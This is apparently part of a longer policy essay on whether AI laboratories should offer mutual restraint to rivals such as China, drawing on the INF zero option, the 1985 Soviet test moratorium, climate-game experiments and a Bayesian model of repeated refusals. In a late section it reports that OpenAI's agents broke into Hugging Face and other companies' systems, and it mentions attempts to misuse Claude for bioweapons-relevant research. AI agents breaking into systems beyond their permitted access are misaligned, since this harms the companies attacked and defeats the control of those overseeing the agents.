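### November in Shenzhen

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development. A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

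Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue also held its own round that month. Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting doesn't mention one. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It still described the November round only as scheduled. If the round was postponed, that is hardly a refusal, though repeated delays would start to look like one.

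Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at the meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

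### Chinese laboratories

A Chinese laboratory could hardly join an international slowdown without its government's approval, so its silence about American proposals is weak evidence of what it would do. Some earlier statements are better evidence. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the Beijing company Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

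That is a promise of restraint that doesn't depend on what rivals do. It is also easy to keep, since each company sets its own thresholds. Eight months later the US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, saying that its research helped to modernise China's military. That probably didn't lead other Chinese companies to expect rewards for signing safety pledges.

In March 2024 two senior Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, joined Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement has much the same purpose, so the idea would probably be familiar to Chinese officials who listen to these scientists.

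An interview that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave in the same year helps to explain why a laboratory might be unwilling. He said that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips. A company that thinks a foreign government is already slowing it down is unlikely to welcome an American competitor's suggestion that everyone slow down. These statements are all more than two years old, and the laboratories have much more to win and lose now. The statements are better evidence that Chinese researchers understand the case for limits than that Chinese companies would accept them.

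### The accord of 29 September

Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that whoever wins AI wins. Sixteen days later, he and leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

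Trump's government agreed to auditing within three weeks of his remark, even though he opposed restraint. Nvidia was also included, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, accepted auditing despite having come out against a slowdown in September. A refusal is therefore evidence about the specific proposal refused, but it may be weak evidence about a related one.

But the accord doesn't limit training, and no foreign rival had to sign it, so it isn't a first instalment of restraint. Neither is the alert channel with China or the understanding on military AI. Governments and companies accepted these agreements partly because they required so little, so their success doesn't make a speed limit much more likely. It does make it harder to argue that the parties can't agree on anything, and auditors who already work inside the laboratories could later check compliance with a limit.

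### Misjudging how willing others are

Both sides may also be misjudging each other. The best evidence that people make this sort of mistake on a global scale comes from climate change. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. When asked how many of their compatriots would say the same, people guessed 43% on average, and they guessed too low in every country.

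People who thought others were willing to contribute were more likely to be willing themselves. One would expect this if many of them were in something like the assurance game, in which too much pessimism can prevent cooperation that most players want.

There are several reasons not to apply the result directly to Washington and Beijing. Saying yes to an interviewer costs nothing, and some of the 69% would presumably not pay. The pessimists may therefore have underestimated how many of their neighbours would say yes but been roughly right about how many would pay. The participants were also guessing about ordinary people in their own country, whereas a government's decision on AI depends on a handful of officials, who have intelligence agencies to study the other side and reasons to hide their own intentions. Governments can also be too optimistic about the other side, as when they start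 a war expecting the enemy to give in quickly.

The survey therefore does not justify scaling up a 10% estimate of China's willingness by the ratio of 69 to 43, but it does support more caution about widely shared pessimism. The belief that the others will never agree can be common in every country and wrong in all of them, and people will not discover the mistake unless somebody asks.

### How far refusals should lower hope

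Once somebody has asked, the answers become evidence too. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival is persuadable. A persuadable rival accepts any one offer 20% of the time, because the timing or the terms are often wrong, and an unpersuadable one always refuses. After n refusals, the chance that the rival is persuadable is:

(0.3 × 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.7)

Multiplying this by 20% gives the chance that the rival accepts the next offer.

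| Refusals so far | Chance that the rival is persuadable | Chance that it accepts the next offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 1.5% | Just under 0.3% |

The break-even chance in the earlier illustration was 0.3%, so on these numbers a laboratory should keep asking until the fifteenth refusal, which would take about fifteen years at one offer a year.

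The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. A pessimist who begins with a 3% chance that the rival is persuadable should stop after the fourth refusal. If the lack of a Chinese answer to Anthropic's June and September proposals counts as two refusals, the next offer would still have a 4.3% chance of success in the original example, but only about 0.4% for the pessimist. Because there have been so few refusals to learn from, people who disagree about China at this stage disagree mainly about the starting estimate.

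The other assumption matters too. If a persuadable rival accepts only 5% of offers, the first offer has a 1.5% chance of success instead of 6%. But each refusal is also less informative, because even a persuadable rival nearly always refuses. After fifteen refusals, the next offer still has about a 0.8% chance of success, and that chance doesn't fall below 0.3% until the thirty-eighth refusal.

The formula also treats each refusal as separate evidence. If a laboratory sends fifteen letters in one summer and the same officials reject them all for the same reason, the laboratory learns little more than it would from one, so it can't fulfil its duty sooner by sending letters faster.

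Hope can also recover. Suppose that after ten refusals the rival country gets a new leader, and there is a one-in-four chance that the new leader's attitude is unrelated to the old one's. In that case the original 30% applies again. The chance that the rival is persuadable becomes:

(0.75 × 4.4%) + (0.25 × 30%) ≈ 10.8%

The next offer now has about a 2.2% chance, roughly what it had after five or six refusals. A change in the reasons for refusing should have a similar effect. If Chinese officials objected that nobody could check an American promise, a working method of verification would remove the objection. If they objected to a freeze that left them behind, the objection might disappear once their laboratories caught up or the terms allowed them to. A serious accident could change both governments' views at once. Conversely, if one government concealed a major incident that it should have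 reported through the new channel, the other would have good reason to become more pessimistic about a larger agreement.

### The zero option

A Cold War offer shows how much a change of leader can matter. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to put 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to negotiate in the meantime. On 18 November 1981 President Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing.

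The Soviet Union would have had to destroy weapons it had built in exchange for NATO cancelling missiles it had not yet deployed. Many observers thought the offer's designers wanted Moscow to refuse, so that NATO could deploy its missiles and blame the Soviets. The offer's main champion in the Pentagon, Richard Perle, was a well-known sceptic of arms control. Alexander Haig, Reagan's Secretary of State, opposed the offer and later wrote that it was absurd to expect the Soviets to accept.

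At first the sceptics were right, and the Soviet Union rejected the zero option. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a private compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He and Reagan came close to a deal at Reykjavik in October 1986, but Gorbachev also insisted on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme. He dropped that condition in February 1987. The treaty on intermediate-range forces they signed that December went further than the 1981 offer, abolishing both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles and admitted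 each other's inspectors to check.

Moscow accepted the zero option within five years of 1983, when there had been excellent evidence that it was unattainable. The refusals of earlier Soviet leaders turned out to be a poor guide to what their successors would do. People still dispute what changed the Soviet position. Some credit the American missiles, which gave Moscow something to gain from a deal. If they are right, the episode supports McGuire, who wants the United States to build up pressure on China before negotiating. Others credit Gorbachev's wish to reduce the burden of the arms race and improve relations with the West, which would have mattered less if his predecessors had lived longer. The missiles and Gorbachev's aims probably both contributed.

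The success of the zero option doesn't show that offers that seem hopeless usually work out. Historians and diplomats tell its story because it succeeded. Far fewer people remember the talks on reducing troops in Central Europe, which ran in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 and ended without an agreement. Trump's proposal for three-way nuclear reductions has also made no progress with China since his first term.

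Historical accounts can make unlikely offers look more successful than they were by leaving out failures. Suppose governments have made 100 offers that nearly everyone expected to fail, and five led to agreements. If history books describe all five successes but only ten of the failures, a reader will think a third of such offers worked, when the true rate is 5%. Nobody has compiled such a list, so the real rate could be higher or much lower. But even 5% is well above zero, and a small chance of success is enough to justify an offer that risks little.

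### When a court accepts that negotiation is futile

International judges sometimes have to decide whether negotiation has become pointless, because some treaties let a state go to court only after talks have failed. In August 2008, during its war with Russia, Georgia sued Russia at the International Court of Justice, accusing it of taking part in ethnic cleansing in breach of the international convention against racial discrimination. The convention let states bring a dispute to the Court only if they had not settled it by negotiation or by the convention's own procedures.

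In *Georgia v. Russia* (2011), the Court voted ten to six not to hear the case. It explained that negotiation takes more than protest or accusation and requires at least "a genuine attempt by one of the disputing parties to engage in discussions" with the other, with a view to settling the dispute. Once a party has made that attempt, a state meets the requirement if the talks have failed, become futile or reached deadlock. Georgia had publicly accused Russia and had been in contact with it about the fighting, but had not tried to negotiate about racial discrimination. The Court therefore did not consider whether such negotiations would have been futile.

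By this standard, nobody can yet call negotiations between the United States and China on restraint futile. The two governments have talked about testing, alerts and military decisions, which are different subjects from restraint, just as a ceasefire was a different subject from racial discrimination. Anthropic's published essays probably wouldn't count as an attempt to negotiate either, since they left it to governments to approach China.

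The Court was deciding when a state may sue, and it had reasons for requiring states to talk first that don't apply to a laboratory. A laboratory with strong evidence that its rival will refuse doesn't have to propose restraint just to have a record of doing so. Still, the Court's order of proof is sensible. Anyone who claims that talks would be futile should be able to point to a genuine attempt on the same subject, whoever made it, and to its result.

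The attempt to negotiate can be short. In the *Mavrommatis* case of 1924, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that even a very short discussion could be enough if one side declared that it would not give way. A single clear statement from China's government that it would never discuss limits on AI development would therefore be strong evidence of deadlock, at least until its leaders or their reasons changed. Xi has made no such statement in public. Trump has come closer, by telling the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global rules that could stifle AI.

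## Whether refused offers change anything

If China's government declared that it would never discuss limits on AI development, an American laboratory could give up hope that Beijing would accept an offer of mutual restraint. The laboratory might still have a reason to make the offer, because people other than Chinese officials would read it.

A refused offer could do good in several ways. Rivals can learn from it what the laboratory would accept, and the laboratory can learn from their answer what they object to. If enough companies make similar offers, people may start to expect restraint from any responsible developer. People in the refusing country who already favour restraint can quote the offer to their leaders. Later negotiators can start from its text, as negotiators did with Reagan's zero option.

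These effects fit into the earlier rule for when an offer is worth making. Let u be the amount by which a refused offer raises the chance of an equally good agreement later, and d, as before, the amount by which it lowers that chance. If rivals are certain to refuse today, the offer is still worth making when

(u − d) × V > C

On the earlier illustrative figures (V = 1,000 and C = 3), u has to exceed d by more than 0.3 percentage points to justify the offer. Someone who thinks a hopeless offer is pointless therefore has to argue that its later effects are negligible, or that the bad ones cancel the good ones. If no agreement will ever be possible, u is zero, and only other benefits, such as safer conduct by the companies themselves, could justify the offer.

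### How new norms spread

The idea that an offer can change what counts as responsible conduct is a claim about norms. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and describes a three-stage life cycle. The cycle begins when people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to accept a new standard. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found the Red Cross, which had to persuade commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war.

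If enough states agree, the norm reaches a tipping point. Other states then follow quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens, because their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in and think well of themselves. By the last stage, hardly anyone debates the norm.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, from cases like women's suffrage and the ban on anti-personnel landmines, that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took 82 years to reach that point, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, when twenty states had adopted it. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The landmine ban spread much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed a treaty by the end of that year.

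Refusal can be the usual response to a new norm for decades before the norm spreads. The refusals of women's suffrage in 1880 did not prove that women would never vote. But many new norms never reach a tipping point. Temperance never spread the way women's suffrage did, even though many of the same people campaigned for both.

Finnemore and Sikkink write that nobody has a theory of why norms reach a tipping point or a way to predict when one will. They consider persuasion central to the early stage, but write that "we have no good way of treating it theoretically". A laboratory can learn from their work that a refused proposal may still succeed later, but not how likely that is.

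The one-third rule also fits AI badly. About half a dozen companies are at the frontier, so two would be enough to meet it. But it also matters which states join, and Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't fully achieve its purpose without it. The landmine ban went ahead without the United States, and a country that gives up mines spares some victims regardless of what the United States does. A speed limit on AI protects hardly anyone if one leading laboratory ignores it, so nearly every company at the frontier is critical.

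Norms tend to be more successful when they are clear and specific, or when they forbid harming innocent people and the causal chain is short. This is promising for embedded evaluators, since anyone can find out whether a company has let them in. Pacing has weaker prospects because the standard is vague and any harm from a training run would come through a long chain of events.

One sign of an emerging norm is that people who break it feel they must explain themselves. The US government explained why it was keeping landmines in South Korea, which it would hardly have done if nobody had expected it to give up the mines. By this test, American AI companies may have begun to accept a norm of pacing, since Anthropic and OpenAI both explained in November how they would go about it. Trump offered no such explanation when he said that whoever wins AI wins.

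### Pledges and uncertain thresholds

Laboratory games offer better evidence about cause and effect, because experimenters can let some groups exchange promises and keep others silent. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni and colleagues put 240 students into groups of six. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group paid in less than €120 altogether, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

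In half of the groups, the experimenters fixed the first three rounds so that three players ended up richer than the other three. Half of the groups could also exchange non-binding pledges about what they meant to pay. The table gives the number of groups that reached the target.

| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal players** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Unequal players** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

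Pledges seem to have helped most where players were unequal, though with only ten groups in each condition, some of the difference may be due to chance. In the successful groups, richer players tended to signal early that they would pay more. A laboratory with a lead could similarly accept a stricter limit than it asks of those behind it. This would also answer the complaint that a freeze favours whoever is ahead.

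In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that pledges can fail to secure cooperation when players don't know how much they must contribute. Groups of ten had to contribute enough tokens to prevent a catastrophe. When the players knew that 150 tokens would be enough, they almost always prevented it, even if they didn't know how much damage it would do. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed, although the players had exchanged proposals and pledges beforehand.

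A simplified example, with invented payoffs, helps to explain why. Suppose ten laboratories would each lose 15 in a disaster, and one unit of restraint costs a laboratory 1. If everyone knows that 150 units are enough and the laboratories have supplied 149, the last unit saves its supplier 15. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more unit within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point:

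gain to the laboratory that supplies it = 0.01 × 15 = 0.15

gain to all ten laboratories = 10 × 0.15 = 1.5

The laboratories would gain collectively from the extra unit, but the one that supplies it gives up 1 and gets back 0.15. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced pledge doesn't change the payoffs.

This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, or whether there is any single threshold. Promises of restraint might therefore fail even among laboratories that all fear a disaster. Better measurement could help. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was small and fail when it was large, and their players' behaviour changed sharply around the predicted dividing line.

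An agreed trigger for slowing down only partly substitutes for knowing the real threshold. Crossing the trigger doesn't itself cause a disaster, so a laboratory may still be tempted to cross it. Barrett concluded that climate negotiators should turn to trade restrictions or technology standards, according to Environment for Development's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*. The equivalent for AI would be a penalty on any company that races alone.

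Promises also seem to work mainly on people who are already willing to cooperate. In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but it did not sway genuine free riders.

### Conciliatory steps without an agreement

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to deal with an opponent who will not negotiate. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, takes a small conciliatory step, and invites the other side to respond. It carries out every step it announces, keeps its ability to retaliate, and continues for a while even if the other side does nothing. Osgood called this GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

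Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested the idea in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals played against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had programmed. In the GRIT version, the opponent stated its general intentions, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when participants exploited it. Other participants faced an opponent that made deceptive announcements, one that silently copied their moves, or one that cooperated half the time.

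GRIT produced the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. Its advantage disappeared near the end, when all four opponents were cooperating in every round without announcements. Lindskold's review of the wider laboratory evidence, published in *Psychological Bulletin* the same year, was also broadly favourable to Osgood's plan.

Announcements alone cannot explain the result, because the deceitful opponent made them too. It probably mattered that the GRIT opponent then did what it had announced. By this standard, Anthropic took a conciliatory step when it admitted evaluators in September, but not when it made its offer in June.

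Games among students are only a rough guide to how companies and states behave. The players risk small sums for an hour or so, answer to no shareholders or voters, and usually learn exactly what the others have done. AI laboratories can't yet check one another's restraint, so pledges may well achieve less among them. But executives and diplomats have months to explain themselves and far more to lose. The games show that promises can matter without enforcement, and they identify a condition under which promises stop mattering, but they can't be used to estimate u. Most of the players also hadn't refused anything before they exchanged pledges, so history is a better source on offers that one government has made and another has turned down.

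### The Soviet test moratorium

On 29 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and he offered to make it permanent if the United States joined. A private American group had proposed a worldwide test ban to Reagan the year before. When the State Department turned the idea down, the group wrote to Moscow instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

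Washington declined to join the moratorium on nuclear tests. In a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the White House argued that tests kept the American arsenal reliable and that nobody could count on a moratorium, because the Soviet Union had broken an earlier one in 1961 with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. Reagan also believed that the Soviets were ahead in modernising their weapons, according to *Reagan not ready yet* (Papers Past). He offered instead to let Soviet experts measure an American test in Nevada.

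American officials also hinted that the Soviets were cheating with small tests. In the interview *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes an unexpected result of that accusation. In October 1985 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that a credible third party might check. Von Hippel found three candidates. An international association of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

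In May 1986 the group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). American scientists began work on the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the work in a resolution dated the same day, *On building seismic stations* (1986), and told its propaganda department to publicise it. The Soviet military strongly opposed the project (Hoffman, *The Glasnost tours*, 2010), and to satisfy it the Americans agreed to turn off their monitors if Soviet testing resumed. Velikhov later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had wanted to drop the project after hardliners objected, and that he had told Gorbachev, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

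Gorbachev extended the moratorium three times while the United States kept testing. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* reports a Soviet count of 26 American tests during the moratorium, four of them unannounced. In December 1986 Soviet officials announced that they would end the moratorium after the first American test of 1987. That test came in early February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month.

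### What the moratorium changed

The moratorium did not change Reagan's mind, and it may have delayed Soviet tests more than it reduced them. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Soviet Union carried out 61 underground explosions from 1984 to 1987, and the United States 62. By mid-September 1987, the Soviets had held 16 tests since the moratorium ended (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*).

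The clearest result was that American scientists went to Kazakhstan to monitor a Soviet testing halt that their own government had refused to join. They went because that government had questioned whether the halt was real. In 1962, talks on banning underground tests had failed because Kennedy insisted on at least five or six on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev would allow no more than two or three. Now Americans were running instruments about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. In April 1988, a group of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy on a larger joint network.

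The project also helped supporters of a test ban in Washington. Officials had long told them that nobody could verify a ban, but Representative Ed Markey could now hold up a seismogram from Kazakhstan in the House. On 8 August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests. This was the first binding moratorium it had passed, and NRDC believed that the project had influenced several moderates. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate that autumn. In 1992 Congress passed a law that suspended testing for nine months and required testing to end in 1996 unless another country was still testing.

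Von Hippel and Kurokawa present the 1992 law as the result of pressure that had been growing since 1986. But by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, Gorbachev had declared a second moratorium and France had joined it, and any of these could have persuaded Congress. Many who tell this story also have a stake in it. Von Hippel helped arrange the project and Paine worked for the NRDC. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) credits the project with breaking the deadlock in negotiations, and both authors belong to the Russian institute that took part. The evidence that the moratorium led to the monitoring is much stronger than the evidence that the monitoring led to the law.

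Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle. The administration called seismic methods unproven while turning down chances to gather better data inside the Soviet Union. If this argument is right, Gorbachev's offer was useful partly because it answered Washington's stated objection and so made the real one easier to see. A laboratory could likewise learn that verification is not a rival's main objection if the rival blames poor verification for its refusal, then refuses again when the verification works.

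An AI laboratory shouldn't expect similar results from an offer alone. Gorbachev stopped testing first and then let in the monitors, so the case is better evidence for acting unilaterally and inviting others to join than for an offer that requires nothing until others accept. The outcome also depended on Congress, which could vote against the president and cut off funding. Chinese supporters of restraint have no comparable power over their government. Members of Congress could use a Chinese offer to press for restraint, but an American offer would have to influence Beijing by another route, perhaps through scientists who advise officials, as Velikhov did.

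### What moved the laboratories in 2026

Anthropic's June offer may have contributed to the laboratories' change of position in 2026, but other events may also explain it. Axios describes the company as the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The employees' statement followed in July and rival companies' endorsements in September. In between, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic.

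The timing favours the break-in as a cause. No rival appears to have accepted the June offer in the nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. After the disclosure, Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Amodei cited it as a reason for his September plan. The vocabulary also changed. In June Anthropic wrote about slowing down or pausing. Amodei later used the phrase "pacing the frontier", which came from the employees' statement he had already signed.

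The break-in doesn't completely explain the July statement. The statement came out only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, with more than a thousand signatures on the first day, so its organisers had probably started earlier. They also asked for the kind of tools that Anthropic had said in June were missing. Anthropic may have influenced them, but people in several laboratories were watching AI take over more of their own work and could have reached the same conclusion independently.

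Amodei's September essay certainly prompted the replies that followed within hours, since Musk, Altman and Hassabis all referred to it. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, so something had changed for him. Yet the essay may have determined little more than when the replies came and how they were worded. The day before, Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz adds that legislators were demanding action with the midterm elections 51 days away, and that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

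Coxon resigned six weeks after the July statement, so he had no part in causing it. His warning came four days before the essay, and Evan Hubinger's agreement made the warning hard to dismiss as one man's opinion. Martin calls the essay the most immediate cause of the September debate. He names the break-in, attempts to misuse Claude for research that could help build bioweapons, and the accumulated effect of many warnings as less immediate causes.

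On this evidence, the break-in probably changed more minds than the June offer did, and the September essay gave rivals something specific to endorse. The June offer could still have mattered because it was already circulating when the break-in happened. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that great shocks lead people to look for new norms, and people can more easily adopt a proposal they have already heard. If that happened here, developers have a reason to publish an offer before a crisis, even if everyone refuses it at the time.

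Dated drafts of the July statement would help settle the question. If the organisers began before 21 July and discussed Anthropic's proposal, the June offer contributed. If they began only after the break-in and nobody mentioned the proposal, the offer probably didn't contribute. Messages between executives would reveal more, and the antitrust lawsuit might make some of them public. Researchers could also ask signatories whether they would have signed in early July, though people are poor judges of what they would have done.

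Comparisons with other shocks would also help. In April, Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos model could find and exploit hidden security flaws prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models, but the heads of the laboratories did not respond with a joint call for pacing. This suggests that an alarming disclosure is not always enough to produce one. The comparison is weak, however, because Mythos had shown a dangerous skill, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems.

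### How refused offers do harm

Refusal can weaken the people who persuaded their own side to make the offer. After the moratorium got no positive response, Soviet negotiators became much less willing to press for a test ban. A foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that a desire "not to offend" Washington had dominated their policy, because Moscow wanted agreements on strategic weapons and conventional forces. Similarly, people at an AI company who opposed an offer could point to its refusal when a colleague suggests another.

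The refusing side may also respond with a diversion. The Reagan administration steered discussion towards CORRTEX, which measures an explosion with a cable lowered into a nearby hole. Inspectors have to prepare the site in advance, so the method cannot catch secret tests. CORRTEX also became an obstacle to the private project, because the administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations in Nevada only if they watched a demonstration of it.

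Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw the method's limitations as virtues, because the longer everyone discussed it, the easier it would be to resist a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the strategy of delay worked. The AI companies' agreement with the White House to hire auditors could have the same effect, even unintentionally, if it satisfied people who would otherwise have pressed for a speed limit.

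Offers that lead nowhere also make people more cynical. In 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* dismissed Gorbachev's moratorium as an attempt to embarrass the United States, made only after the Soviets had finished their tests for the year. When Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down in September 2026, he added that failing to do so might show their calls for pacing to be "an election-season psyop". A company that calls for restraint and then changes nothing makes such suspicions more believable, and people may then distrust the next offer even if it comes from a more serious company.

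Abandoning restraint probably does more lasting damage than refusing it. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 with almost no warning, and the White House was still citing those tests in 1985. In 1986, the Soviet Union said about two months ahead what would end its new moratorium. A laboratory that slows down while it waits for its rivals should likewise announce at the start how long it will wait and what would make it speed up again.
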